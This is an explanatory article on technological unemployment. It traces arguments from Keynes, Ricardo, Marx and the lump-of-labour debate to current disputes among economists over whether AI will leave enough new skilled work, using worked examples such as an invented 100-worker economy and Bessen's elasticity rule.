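# Technological unemployment and new skilled jobs: the arguments on each side

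## What the question asks

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises because machines replace labour faster than people find new uses for it. Machines have taken over work for centuries, and so far new occupations have appeared as old ones shrank. Many of the new ones have required long training. Economists disagree about whether new occupations will keep providing enough jobs for the people whose work disappears. They also disagree about whether machines will eventually do the new skilled work, including engineering and research. Both disputes have intensified since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and artificial intelligence (AI) began to take on parts of the work of programmers, lawyers and office staff.

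### Keynes's definition and his forecast

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, called technological unemployment "a new disease" and defined it as unemployment that arises when the discovery of ways to save labour is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, machines can destroy many jobs without causing technological unemployment if people find new uses for labour as quickly, but even slow job losses can cause it if new uses come more slowly still.

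Keynes was writing during a world depression, but he thought technological unemployment was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and looked a hundred years ahead. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was rising as well. He predicted that by 2030 people in the advanced countries would live between four and eight times as well as in 1930. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly over. He granted that the desire to outdo one's neighbours may have no limit, but he thought other needs could be fully met, and that people would then rather spend their energy on something other than getting richer. Since most people would still want some work, they would share what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

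Keynes's fifteen-hour week will not arrive by 2030, but people have taken more of their economic gains as free time than the length of the working week suggests. Crafts (2022), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that the lifetime hours of leisure and home production a person in the United Kingdom could expect rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected. Much of the increase came at the end of life, because people live longer and spend many more years in retirement.

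Keynes never explained why people might fail to find new uses for labour, as the economist Daniel Susskind complains in *Work, Out of Reach* (2026). Most of the later debate is an attempt to supply that explanation or to show that none is needed.

### Tasks, occupations and lost jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a contract clause, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer drafts clauses, but also wins a client's trust, judges which risks are worth running and takes responsibility for the result. *The End of Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses this example to distinguish what an AI system can do from what a firm no longer needs. A law firm could have a system that drafts good briefs and still be some way from reorganising itself to manage with few lawyers. This is why economists' main model of automation starts from tasks.

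A skilled job is one that needs expertise gained through study, apprenticeship or long practice. The term covers a toolmaker as well as a surgeon, and does not mean the same as "well paid" or "white-collar".

A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job because a machine took over its tasks. They may find another job within a month, or never. The official unemployment rate is a poor guide to which happens, because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A displaced worker of sixty who stops looking is no longer counted, so the rate can leave out many displaced workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, asked 69 economists what would follow if AI advanced extremely fast. They forecast an unemployment rate of about 6 per cent, lower than in the years after the 2008 financial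 crisis. But they also expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050, and attributed roughly half of that fall to AI.

Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a calculation by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the group RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth implied. Employers had mostly stopped hiring people rather than dismissed them. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of a hiring boom during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. A graduate whom no firm hires is not a displaced worker in the strict sense, and layoff counts will miss that graduate.

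### An economy of 100 workers

Suppose a small economy has 100 workers, all employed: 40 weavers, 30 farmers, 20 builders and 10 nurses. A new loom lets 20 weavers make as much cloth as 40 made before, so the workshops dismiss the other 20. Those 20 people can find work again in three ways.

The workshops may take back some of the displaced weavers to do the same work. Cloth is now cheaper, and if customers buy a quarter more of it, the workshops need 25 weavers, so five return. Others may move into occupations that already exist. Households that spend less on cloth have money left for house repairs and nursing, so builders and nurses together hire eight more people. The rest have to look for work in occupations that did not exist before the loom. In this example, the workshops now need two loom repairers and two designers of patterns for machine weaving.

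| Occupation | Before the loom | Just after | Some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Farming | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Building | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Nursing | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Loom repair and pattern design | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| No job | 0 | 20 | 3 |

The numbers in this example are invented, and different ones could have left nobody out of work, or fifteen people. The amount of work is not fixed at 100 jobs or at 80. Economists call the belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy.

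Keynes's short week is another way to absorb the same shock. Just after the loom arrives, 80 people working five days a week supply 400 days of labour. If all 100 people shared those days, each would work four. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a prominent economist's claim that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Among 100 people, both supply 300 days of labour a week, but with 40 per cent unemployment only 60 people have a wage, while with a three-day week all 100 do.

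### Four questions

"Will there be new skilled jobs?" runs together several questions, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the next.

One question is how many new jobs appear compared with how many are still needed. The loom destroyed 20 jobs and created four. The two other routes had already absorbed 13 people, so new occupations needed to supply only seven jobs for everyone to have work.

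The question also concerns how skilled the new jobs are. A job repairing looms and a job sweeping up lint would add the same number to the employment total. But a repair job that requires three years of training probably pays well, while a sweeping job will pay little because an employer can fill it in a morning.

It also matters who can get the new jobs. Even if total employment recovers, the repairers may be farmers' children fresh from an apprenticeship, while a 55-year-old weaver who has never handled a spanner remains out of work.

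Finally, how long do people keep the new work? Machines might take over pattern design five years after it began, so anyone who had spent three of those years learning it would get only two years of work from the training. If each new occupation lasted a shorter time than the one before, people would keep training for jobs that were about to disappear.

### Jobs out of reach and jobs that do not exist

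Susskind divides technological unemployment into two types. In the frictional type, there are enough jobs, but people cannot or will not take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or want to protect their idea of who they are. He calls this last cause an identity mismatch and thinks it is the least explored of the three. In the structural type, there is too little work for people to do, however well trained and willing to move they are.

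The three people without a job in the invented economy are frictionally unemployed if a hospital across the mountains has three vacancies for nurses, and structurally unemployed if nobody anywhere wants to hire. Comparing vacancies with the number of unemployed people is therefore a rough first test. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, noted in July 2026 that American job openings about matched the number of unemployed people. That counts against a general shortage of jobs at that date, though the unemployed people may not suit the open jobs.

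Susskind concedes that the distinction hardly matters to the person out of work, but it matters a good deal for remedies. Retraining and help with moving house can get people into available jobs, but they do little when the jobs aren't there.

Susskind expects the frictional type to matter most for now and in the medium run. In a later lecture, *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) explains how frictional unemployment could become structural. Machines replace people at some tasks and raise the demand for people at others. Past alarms proved false because people underestimated the second effect. Further progress could weaken that effect, however, as machines take on more of the tasks to which displaced workers would have moved. He calls this possible but not inevitable, and he describes demand for human work shrinking slowly rather than collapsing suddenly. In an interview with the online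 magazine BRINK, he described the structural problem as a shortage of *well-paid* work. That condition is much easier to meet than a lack of any work.

### Who holds which view

In *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), Teddy Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the prominent views into three loose camps, based on when each camp expects AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strong it expects job creation to be.

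| Camp | AI does many tasks reliably | Job creation | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), the economist Anton Korinek |
| The patient | In more than 10 years | Moderate | The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the economist Daron Acemoglu |
| The excited | Views vary | Strong | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the economist David Autor |

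The alarmed assume that AI will become able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, that employers will then use it in place of staff, and that new jobs will not make up the loss. The patient reject the first two assumptions. They argue that AI systems learn less flexibly than people, make errors that somebody has to check for, and fit badly into existing firms. They point out that factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. The excited reject the third assumption. They expect AI to raise demand for the tasks that only people can do, leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere, and make new kinds of business possible.

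Tawil also distinguishes among those excited about AI. Andreessen and Tan expect markets to create the jobs without help, and Andreessen writes that technology never destroys jobs. Autor, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), by contrast thinks a good outcome depends on how people design and use AI. He calls his optimism "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

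The dispute about jobs seems to divide experts more than the one about AI. In the working paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how quickly such AI would come.

Some positions fall between the camps. Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is fairly confident both that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment and that it will push many people through unpleasant job changes, often at lower wages. Some people also change their views. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Lichtenberg reports that a year later Amodei suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job,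 the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill the worker's day. The following month he warned again of lasting job loss. McCrory, his own head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. This does not strictly contradict Amodei's warnings, since McCrory looks no more than a year ahead.

In February 2026 the economists Autor, Korinek of the University of Virginia and Natasha Sarin of Yale debated the question in a New York Times round table, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) has summarised. Korinek argued that the sums AI companies are investing make sense only as a bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing capacity. Autor replied that those companies could succeed without ending work for everyone else. Silicon Valley has never employed many people, and employment in the rest of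 the economy grew strongly during its rise. Korinek agreed that the bet might fail, but added that the historical link between new technology and rising employment might fail too.

Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, joined the two of them for a Wall Street Journal exchange in June. She is concerned about the transition. In a New York Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted in April as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she said the debate dwells too much on what the technology can do. Many hospitals, for example, kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them. She wants to know of the coming shock, "how painful is it going to be?" In the same report, Korinek worried that the shock may be permanent, whereas governments built their safety nets for temporary ones. He was then about to take leave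 to join Anthropic, though he had held this view for years. Autor answered in June, in *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (quoted by MIT News), that he does not foresee a world in which human judgment, empathy and know-how "have no economic value".

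## The lump-of-labour fallacy and its limits

Critics often accuse people who predict lasting technological unemployment of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed and so people must lose whatever work machines gain. This criticism is valid against anyone who reasons that way, but it is less clear that today's pessimists do. The phrase was also first used in a different dispute.

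### Schloss and the washers

David Schloss investigated working conditions in London and later became a senior official at Britain's Board of Trade. In 1891 he published an article on why workmen disliked piece-work, in which employers pay for each item made instead of each hour worked. In a passage he reprinted in his book *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, Schloss describes a dockyard worker who made washers with a boring machine. The man felt guilty because piece-work had led him to make about twice as many as before. "I am taking away the work of another man," he said.

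Schloss traced this guilt to what he called "the theory of the Lump of Labour", which holds that there is a fixed amount of work to do and that each man should do little enough of it to leave some for everybody else. He replied that nobody thinking clearly would create jobs by giving up steam ploughs for iron ones, then iron for wooden ones, and finally scratching the ground with their fingers. He thought holding back at work was just as foolish, because wages come out of what the nation produces. But he expressly left the length of the working day out of his argument, and he thought an eight-hour day highly desirable so long as people worked as well as they healthily could during it.

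The accusation is older than the name "lump of labour". The Belgian economist Walter Van Trier, in an account translated in Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID*, traces it to a 1780 pamphlet that historians attribute to the magistrate Dorning Rasbotham. Rioters in Lancashire had attacked cotton machinery the year before. Rasbotham presented them as arguing that there was "a certain quantity of labour to be performed", so that machines doing a quarter of it would put a quarter of the hands out of work, and he called the principle false. In 1833 E. C. Tufnell made a similar charge against trade unions that wanted a ten-hour day. He claimed they expected owners to build a sixth more mills if each mill ran a sixth less time. Economists later applied Schloss's phrase to both disputes, although Schloss had left one of them out.

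### The argument against AI pessimists

David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which the firm published in May 2026. He describes fear of AI as the old fallacy "with updated branding".

1. AI could cause lasting unemployment across the whole economy only if there were a fixed amount of useful work, so that people lost whatever AI did.
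2. Human wants are not fixed. When food gets cheaper, people spend more on housing, health, travel and pets.
3. When a powerful input becomes cheap, people use more of it and make things that were not worth making before. Cheap fossil fuels put whalers out of business, but also gave the world plastics. AI is now making thinking cheap.
4. The amount of work that people want done will therefore grow.
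5. The additional work will employ people.
6. AI will therefore not cause lasting unemployment across the whole economy.

George spends most of his theoretical argument on premises 2 and 3. He admits in a footnote that demand for particular goods can run out, since few households want a third car. But he thinks a pessimist must then also believe that demand for thinking has run out, which he finds absurd when so much remains to be done in robotics, space and biotechnology. He gives premise 5 much less theoretical support. He writes that higher productivity should raise the demand for labour "because labor becomes more valuable", and otherwise relies on history, such as the movement of American farm workers into factories and offices.

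In a February 2024 New York Times column on immigration, the economist Paul Krugman called the lump-of-labour fallacy a zombie idea and predicted that neither AI nor immigrants would ultimately take away jobs. George also treats "other workers" and machines the same way.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the answer. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* that the firm has invested billions in AI, from the developers of the largest models to start-ups that want to disrupt older industries. If the public sees AI as a destroyer of jobs, governments may regulate it and firms may buy it more slowly. This interest is a good reason to check George's selection of evidence, but it doesn't affect whether his premises are true.

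### Shorter working hours

Critics of shorter hours used the lump-of-labour charge before it was applied to fears about AI. In the invented economy of 100 workers, a four-day week gave everyone a job after the loom arrived, but only if there were still 400 days of labour to share. If the workshops had to pay weavers five days' wages for four days' work, an hour of weaving would cost a quarter more, cloth prices would rise and customers would buy less. The owners might also buy another loom. There would then be fewer than 400 days to share, and a campaigner who had promised 20 new jobs by assuming that the total was fixed would have made the mistake Schloss described.

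Shorter hours need not have that result, though. In 1909 the British economist Sydney Chapman argued that long hours tire people, so that beyond a certain point each extra hour reduces what they can do the next day. Cutting long hours therefore reduces output by a smaller proportion than it reduces hours. He also thought that a free market would settle on hours that were too long, because an employer who gave his workers more rest would risk losing them to a rival who offered slightly higher pay and would then benefit from their energy.

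In a 2000 chapter, *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, the trade unionist and blogger Tom Walker quantified this idea using the economist Edward Denison's 1962 estimates that a worker's weekly output peaks at 48.6 hours a week and output per hour peaks at 33.9. On those figures, cutting a 42-hour week to 37.8 hours would raise hourly output by 4.9 per cent and reduce each worker's weekly output by 5.6 per cent. To produce as much as before, firms would need 5.9 per cent more full-time workers.

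Some costs of employing a person do not depend on hours. Walker assumes that these make up a fifth of the total and estimates that cutting hours by a tenth would therefore raise hourly labour costs by 1.2 per cent. The correct figure is about 2.2 per cent, which is still less than half of the productivity gain.

The calculation is fragile because it draws a straight line between two old estimates and assumes that hourly wages stay roughly the same, so weekly pay would fall. Walker also concedes that firms would pay the extra costs immediately but see the gains later. However, he does not assume a fixed amount of work, so anyone who thinks shorter hours would reduce employment has to dispute his estimates rather than accuse him of the lump-of-labour fallacy.

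### Immigration

The charge is much stronger against the belief that every immigrant with a job has taken it from someone born in the country. American data after the pandemic went against that belief. In a companion column, Krugman reported that the American labour force had grown by 2.9 million in four years, and that all of the growth came from foreign-born workers. Yet unemployment among native-born workers averaged just under 3.7 per cent in 2023, as low as at any time since the government began collecting the figures.

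Unemployment figures would miss any native-born people whom immigrants had pushed out of the labour force altogether, and the share of native-born adults in the labour force did fall slightly after 2019. But in January 2020, before the pandemic and the rise in immigration, the US Congressional Budget Office had already forecast a fall in participation because a large generation was about to retire. Krugman (2024), in *Look at the numbers; immigrants aren't taking 'our' jobs*, took this as evidence that native-born people were leaving work because of age, not a lack of jobs.

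Conditions at the time favoured the argument. Government aid after the pandemic had greatly increased spending, and an economy short of workers can absorb newcomers more easily than one in a slump. The charge of fallacy also has little bearing on wages. Tablet's *Krugman vs. Krugman* cites a 2006 column in which Krugman wrote that immigration hurt many of the worst-off native-born Americans. By 2024 he had come to agree with most labour economists that immigrants mostly take different jobs from the native-born. Noahpinion's *Did immigration bring down inflation?* adds that immigrants tend to lower one another's wages.

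Immigration fits the argument better than shorter hours do because immigrants are also customers. They compete for jobs, but they also create work for others by spending their wages on food, rent and haircuts. According to Noahpinion, these effects roughly cancel out for the native-born. A shorter working week brings no new customers, and its effect on jobs depends on costs and fatigue. AI is a harder case still, because a machine may need electricity and repairs but has no wage to spend. The extra spending must come from its owners or from customers who now pay lower prices, and they may spend the money on things made by more machines.

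### Who believes in the lump?

Walker's more basic complaint is that economists attribute the belief in a fixed amount of work to people who never held it. He compares the fallacy to Piltdown Man, the forged fossil that misled scientists for four decades. His main example is a 1996 paper on work-sharing in Germany by the economist Jennifer Hunt, which begins by calling the idea a "wide-spread popular belief". She offered no evidence that advocates of work-sharing reason that way.

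Walker also found that economists disagree about why the belief is wrong. According to the *Oxford Dictionary of Economics*, the mistake is ignoring the effect of wages on the demand for labour. In the Routledge dictionary, it is underestimating what governments can do to stimulate an economy, and in a Canadian one, it is forgetting new wants and industries. Hunt's explanation was that employers who find labour less attractive will use more of other inputs. Richard Layard and colleagues instead expected shorter hours to raise inflation until the government let unemployment rise again to stop it.

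Walker goes too far in treating these explanations as contradictory. A belief can be false for several reasons, and the amount of work can grow over decades even if a sudden rise in labour costs would reduce it next year. But new wants are a reason to expect more work, while higher costs and inflation are reasons to expect less. A critic who uses growth to show that shorter hours are unnecessary, and costs to show that they would fail, still has to work out which effect is larger in the particular case.

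Schloss did find some people who came close to believing that the amount of work is fixed. A labourers' union in Bradford warned its members that doing double the required work left others without employment all year. A London trade unionist claimed that a furniture factory would need a third more workers if it abolished piece-work. But some of the men Schloss met held back because they expected their employer to cut the pay per item as soon as they earned too much, a fear that doesn't require a theory of the whole economy.

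The supposed fallacy can be close to the truth for a single trade. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory"* quotes the American economist Robert Hoxie, who in 1917 explained the thinking of the unions he had studied. They reasoned that the public spends a roughly constant sum on what a trade makes, so if its members produce twice as much, the price falls and other people benefit. Hoxie accepted the economists' answer for society as a whole in the long run, but he wrote that workers face "immediate need and rival social groups".

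The British economist Philip Wicksteed had already written in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* that the wish to keep one's own product scarce is "always privately true and always publicly false". Plentiful tin makes life easier for millions but ruins the Cornish tin miner. He also explained why onlookers side with the miner. If a hundred families each lose five shillings a week, a quarter of their income, while five hundred others each gain one shilling, a twentieth of theirs, the total loss equals the total gain, but the loss hurts more than the gain helps.

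A weaver who says that the loom will put weavers out of work may be right. He commits the lump-of-labour fallacy only if he concludes from this that the country will have fewer jobs overall.

### The fallacy fallacy

Susskind accepts that the amount of work is not fixed but still rejects the conclusion. Economists who accuse others of the lump-of-labour fallacy are right that technological progress increases the amount of work to do, but he argues that they wrongly assume people will do the added work. He called this mistake the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy" in a TED talk on three myths about the future of work, described in the Australian trade magazine HRM Online. In the numbered argument above, he accepts premises 2, 3 and 4 and denies premise 5.

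A thought experiment shows the gap. An island has 100 people who never run out of things to want. They do all the work themselves, each working 40 hours a week for a total of 4,000, and they pay one another in fish. Nobody will work for less than two fish an hour. Then an islander invents a machine that does an hour of human work, at any task, for one fish, and the islanders can build as many of these machines as they like.

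Once the islanders no longer have to fish, they start to want painted houses, music at dinner and a written history of the island. Each new want creates a task that can be done by a neighbour for two fish or by a machine for one. The islanders want 8,000 hours' worth of work a week after ten years and 16,000 after twenty, and machines do all of it.

Work on the island has quadrupled, so there is no fixed lump of labour, yet nobody has a paid job. Whether this is bad for the islanders depends on who owns the machines. If every islander has an equal share, they may live well. If one family owns them all, the others still have many wants but no fish to pay with. George responds to worries about inequality by arguing that the very rich will have to spend their money somewhere and will create new service industries. But the rich family on the island spends its money on services that machines provide,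 which creates no paid jobs for the others.

The island example does not show that any of this will happen, because it assumes the point in dispute. An economist would first question the assumption that the islanders can have as many machines as they like. If machines were scarce, people might keep some tasks through comparative advantage, although perhaps at wages too low to live on. The islanders might also prefer a neighbour's singing to a machine's, in which case the machine would not be doing the same task.

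Other replies are empirical. A review of Susskind's book in the online magazine UnHerd objects that he assumes a way can be found to automate almost every kind of human work, when AI has succeeded mainly at games with clear rules and at recognising patterns. The reviewer also holds that creativity requires a conscious mind. The review predates ChatGPT, and its account of what AI can do is now badly out of date. Its demand for evidence holds up better, because Susskind's argument depends on machines taking over tasks faster than new tasks suited to people appear.

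The historical record supports premise 5. Susskind (2025) concedes this in a lecture that calls the period up to now the "Age of Labour", because new technology has always left enough demand for human work. George thinks anyone who expects a break with this record must offer more than "frantic handwaving", and it is fair to put the burden of proof on them. But the record comes from machines that could do only some of the new tasks they made possible, so it is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of them.

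### What the charge can settle

The lump-of-labour objection refutes one inference, that if AI can do 30 per cent of today's work, 30 per cent of workers will have nothing to do. The inference fails because the amount of work will change. Anyone who predicts unemployment by counting the tasks that AI can perform must also account for new demand for labour.

A pessimist who gives that account has answered the charge. Lichtenberg reports, for instance, that Korinek expects artificial general intelligence to make labour "optional for the economy", which is a claim about who will do the work, however much of it there is. The charge also does not establish that new jobs will come quickly, require skill or go to displaced workers. George himself expects "painful transitions". He cites surveys in which more than 90 per cent of firms estimate that AI has had no effect on their employment so far,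 but he concedes in a footnote that firms' expectations lean towards job losses.

Krugman's emphasis has shifted since his 2024 columns. *Technology and Jobs* (Krugman, 2025) opens with the economist David Ricardo, who changed his mind in 1821 and conceded that new machinery could make society richer while hurting workers and reducing employment.

In a 1942 article on technological unemployment, the economist Hans Neisser described a race between the displacement of workers and the investment that could employ them again. He thought it impossible to predict the winner "on purely theoretical grounds" (quoted in EconoSpeak, *Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens enlist zombie government policy ponies*, 2017). If Neisser was right, no general principle determines whether displaced workers will find work. That depends on how much demand grows when production becomes cheaper and on how much of the extra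 work goes to people.

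## How cheaper production can raise the demand for workers

When the loom in the invented economy of 100 workers put 20 weavers out of a job, it also made cloth cheaper, and most of the jobs they found later depended on that lower price. Economists of the early nineteenth century built a general argument on this effect, now known as compensation theory, which holds that machines that displace workers also create the demand that employs them again. Customers buy more of a product when its price falls, so the trade may rehire some of its workers. If customers end up spending less on the product in total, they have money left for other things, which other workers make. Building and repairing the machines also takes workers. And employers with smaller wage bills have spare capital, which earns nothing until they invest it elsewhere.

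Cheaper production can raise the demand for workers in all of these ways. The dispute is over whether they create as many jobs as the machines removed, and how long that takes.

### Ricardo's retraction

David Ricardo believed for years that machinery would not reduce the overall demand for workers. He explained his reasoning and withdrew the claim in "On Machinery", a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings while customers want only twice as many, some stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the capital that used to pay them still exists, and Ricardo had assumed that its owners would use it to hire the same number of people to make something else. He didn't expect them to run out of things to make, because he agreed with Adam Smith that the size of the stomach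 limits the desire for food, while nothing limits the desire for clothes, houses and furniture.

He now thought this was wrong about workers, though still right about landlords and capitalists. In his new example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, leaving him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. But after taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for the next year's wages, so more than half of his workers lose their jobs. With the machine, the remaining workers produce £7,500 a year, which covers their wages and his £2,000 profit, so he has no reason to regret the change.

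Ricardo traced his earlier mistake to the belief that whatever raises owners' income must also raise a country's total output. In the example, profit stays the same, but output, which workers depend on, halves.

Ricardo did not think the loss had to last. Cheaper goods let the owner save more out of the same profit and use those savings to hire more people. Ricardo expected the yearly savings soon to exceed what the machine had taken away. He also wrote that he had imagined machinery "suddenly discovered, and extensively used" only to make the principle clear, and that inventions actually come gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings. He opposed discouraging machines, because owners would then move their capital abroad and employ nobody at home with it. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed the example with modern production theory and identified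 two sets of assumptions under which it holds. This fits Ricardo's claim, which was only that machinery *may* reduce output and employment.

### Marx and the carpet factory

In *Capital*, Karl Marx (1867) attacked the idea that machinery frees capital to employ the workers it displaces, which he attributed to James Mill, John Stuart Mill and several others. In his example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 men at £30 a year each, then replaces 50 of them with machinery that costs £1,500. The money that paid the 50 men is tied up in the machinery, so none is left to hire them for other work. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the other £500 would employ about 16 of them, or fewer once the manufacturer had bought materials for them to work on.

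Marx did not think jobs in machine-building could make up for the lost jobs either. The £1,500 had all gone to wages, but when spent on machinery it also has to cover the machine-maker's materials and profit, so it pays fewer people. Because the machinery lasts for years, its builders stay busy only if one carpet manufacturer after another replaces workers with machines. More generally, he argued that if customers buy no more carpet than before, building and running the machines must take less labour than they replace, or the machine-made carpet would not be cheaper.

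The dismissed men also stop spending their £1,500 on food and clothing, and unless somebody else buys those goods, the people who make them lose work too. Total spending need not stay low for long, though, because the manufacturer does not buy new machinery every year. From the second year on he saves most of the £1,500. If he cuts his prices, his customers can spend the saving, and if he doesn't, he can spend or invest it himself. However, the spending may shift to goods that take few people to make.

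Marx conceded that machinery could increase employment in other industries, but denied that this had anything to do with compensation theory. The factories needed more coal and iron, so many more men went down the mines. Machine-spun yarn was so cheap and plentiful that hand-loom weavers earned more and people flocked into the trade. Their number reached 800,000 before the power loom ruined them. Marx was harsh about the kind of work most of the new jobs involved. In the 1861 census for England and Wales, he found 94,145 people in five new industries (gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways). He also found about 1.2 million servants, roughly as many people as worked in all the textile factories and mines together. Ricardo had already remarked that workers should want the rich to spend on servants instead of furniture, since it employs more people.

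Marx also did not think the jobs would go to displaced workers. He argued that a carpet-maker trained to do one operation was worth little in any other trade, and that each industry had new recruits every year to fill its vacancies.

### The elasticity rule

Marx and the economists he attacked agreed that sales usually grow when machines make a product cheaper. Whether a trade keeps its workers depends on how much sales grow.

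The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If it stays at 2, each one per cent price cut raises purchases by about two per cent, and halving the price through many such cuts quadruples them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derives the rule that higher productivity raises employment when this elasticity is above 1. He assumes that labour is the only cost, that competition keeps the price down to that cost, and that wages and customers' incomes stay the same.

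1. The number of workers a trade needs is the quantity it sells divided by the output of each worker.
2. Output per worker rises by a factor *a*. Each item now takes 1/*a* as much labour, so its price falls to 1/*a* of what it was.
3. If the elasticity is *e*, purchases rise by a factor of *a*^*e*.
4. Employment therefore changes by a factor of *a*^*e* / *a*, which is *a*^(*e* − 1).

If a new machine doubles output per worker, then *a* is 2 and the price halves.

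| Elasticity | Purchases | Employment in the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as many workers |
| 1 | 2 times as many | The same number |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 2 times as many workers |

A machine adds jobs to a trade if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. Ricardo's stocking trade has an elasticity of 0.5, because sales doubled when the price fell to a quarter, and it would have kept half its workers. In the invented economy, customers bought a quarter more cloth when the price halved, an elasticity of about 0.32.

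Under these assumptions, all of the trade's income goes to wages, so employment rises and falls with how much customers spend on its product. If elasticity is below 1, they spend less on it when the price falls, and the money they save can pay for jobs in other trades. If elasticity is above 1, they spend more, but some of the extra is money they used to spend elsewhere, so the country as a whole gains fewer jobs than the trade does.

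Real trades have costs other than labour, which makes it harder to keep all the workers employed. If wages make up half the price of a chair, doubling output per worker lets the price fall by only a quarter. The workshop still has to sell twice as many chairs to need the same staff, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.4. If the owners keep the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and the workshop needs fewer people.

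### Cotton, steel and cars

In 1958 American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry over 500,000. By 2011 the figures were 16,000 and 100,000. But Bessen points out that textiles, steel and car-making added workers for more decades than they lost them, and that productivity rose fast both when employment was growing and when it was shrinking. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

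Bessen's explanation is that the elasticity of demand falls as a product gets cheaper. People have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy one set of clothes and little else, so a lower price leads them to buy cloth for many more uses, from a second shirt to curtains. Once cloth is very cheap, most of those uses are already covered, and another price cut barely increases sales. Bessen estimated the elasticity for each industry near the beginning and end of its history.

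| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

By the rule above, doubling output per worker in cotton would have more than doubled employment in 1810 and halved it in 1995.

Bessen calls the estimates very rough. They rest on one assumed pattern for how people value the uses of a product, and a smooth curve is easy to fit to data that move in one direction for a century. Growing incomes also raised demand, but he argues that prices mattered more, because income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011 while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. Foreign competition explains part of the later job losses, since employment fell below what his model predicts in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

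If customers want only a few more manufactured goods but many more services, the theory predicts that computers should reduce employment in manufacturing but not elsewhere. Consistent with this, *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) found that computer use in American industries between 1984 and 2007 was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing and a weak rise in employment in other industries.

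Faster technical progress adds jobs faster while the elasticity of demand is above 1. But it also lowers the price sooner to the point where customers have enough, so Bessen would apply his analysis only ten or twenty years ahead. Much of the argument about programmers depends on how far demand for software is from that point.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers became the best-known example of this mechanism after Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, collected the figures. A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, and by 2015 there were about 400,000. Yet the number of tellers held steady, even rising slightly. According to a reprint of the article in ATM Marketplace, cash machines took over much of the counter work, and the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run,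 so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

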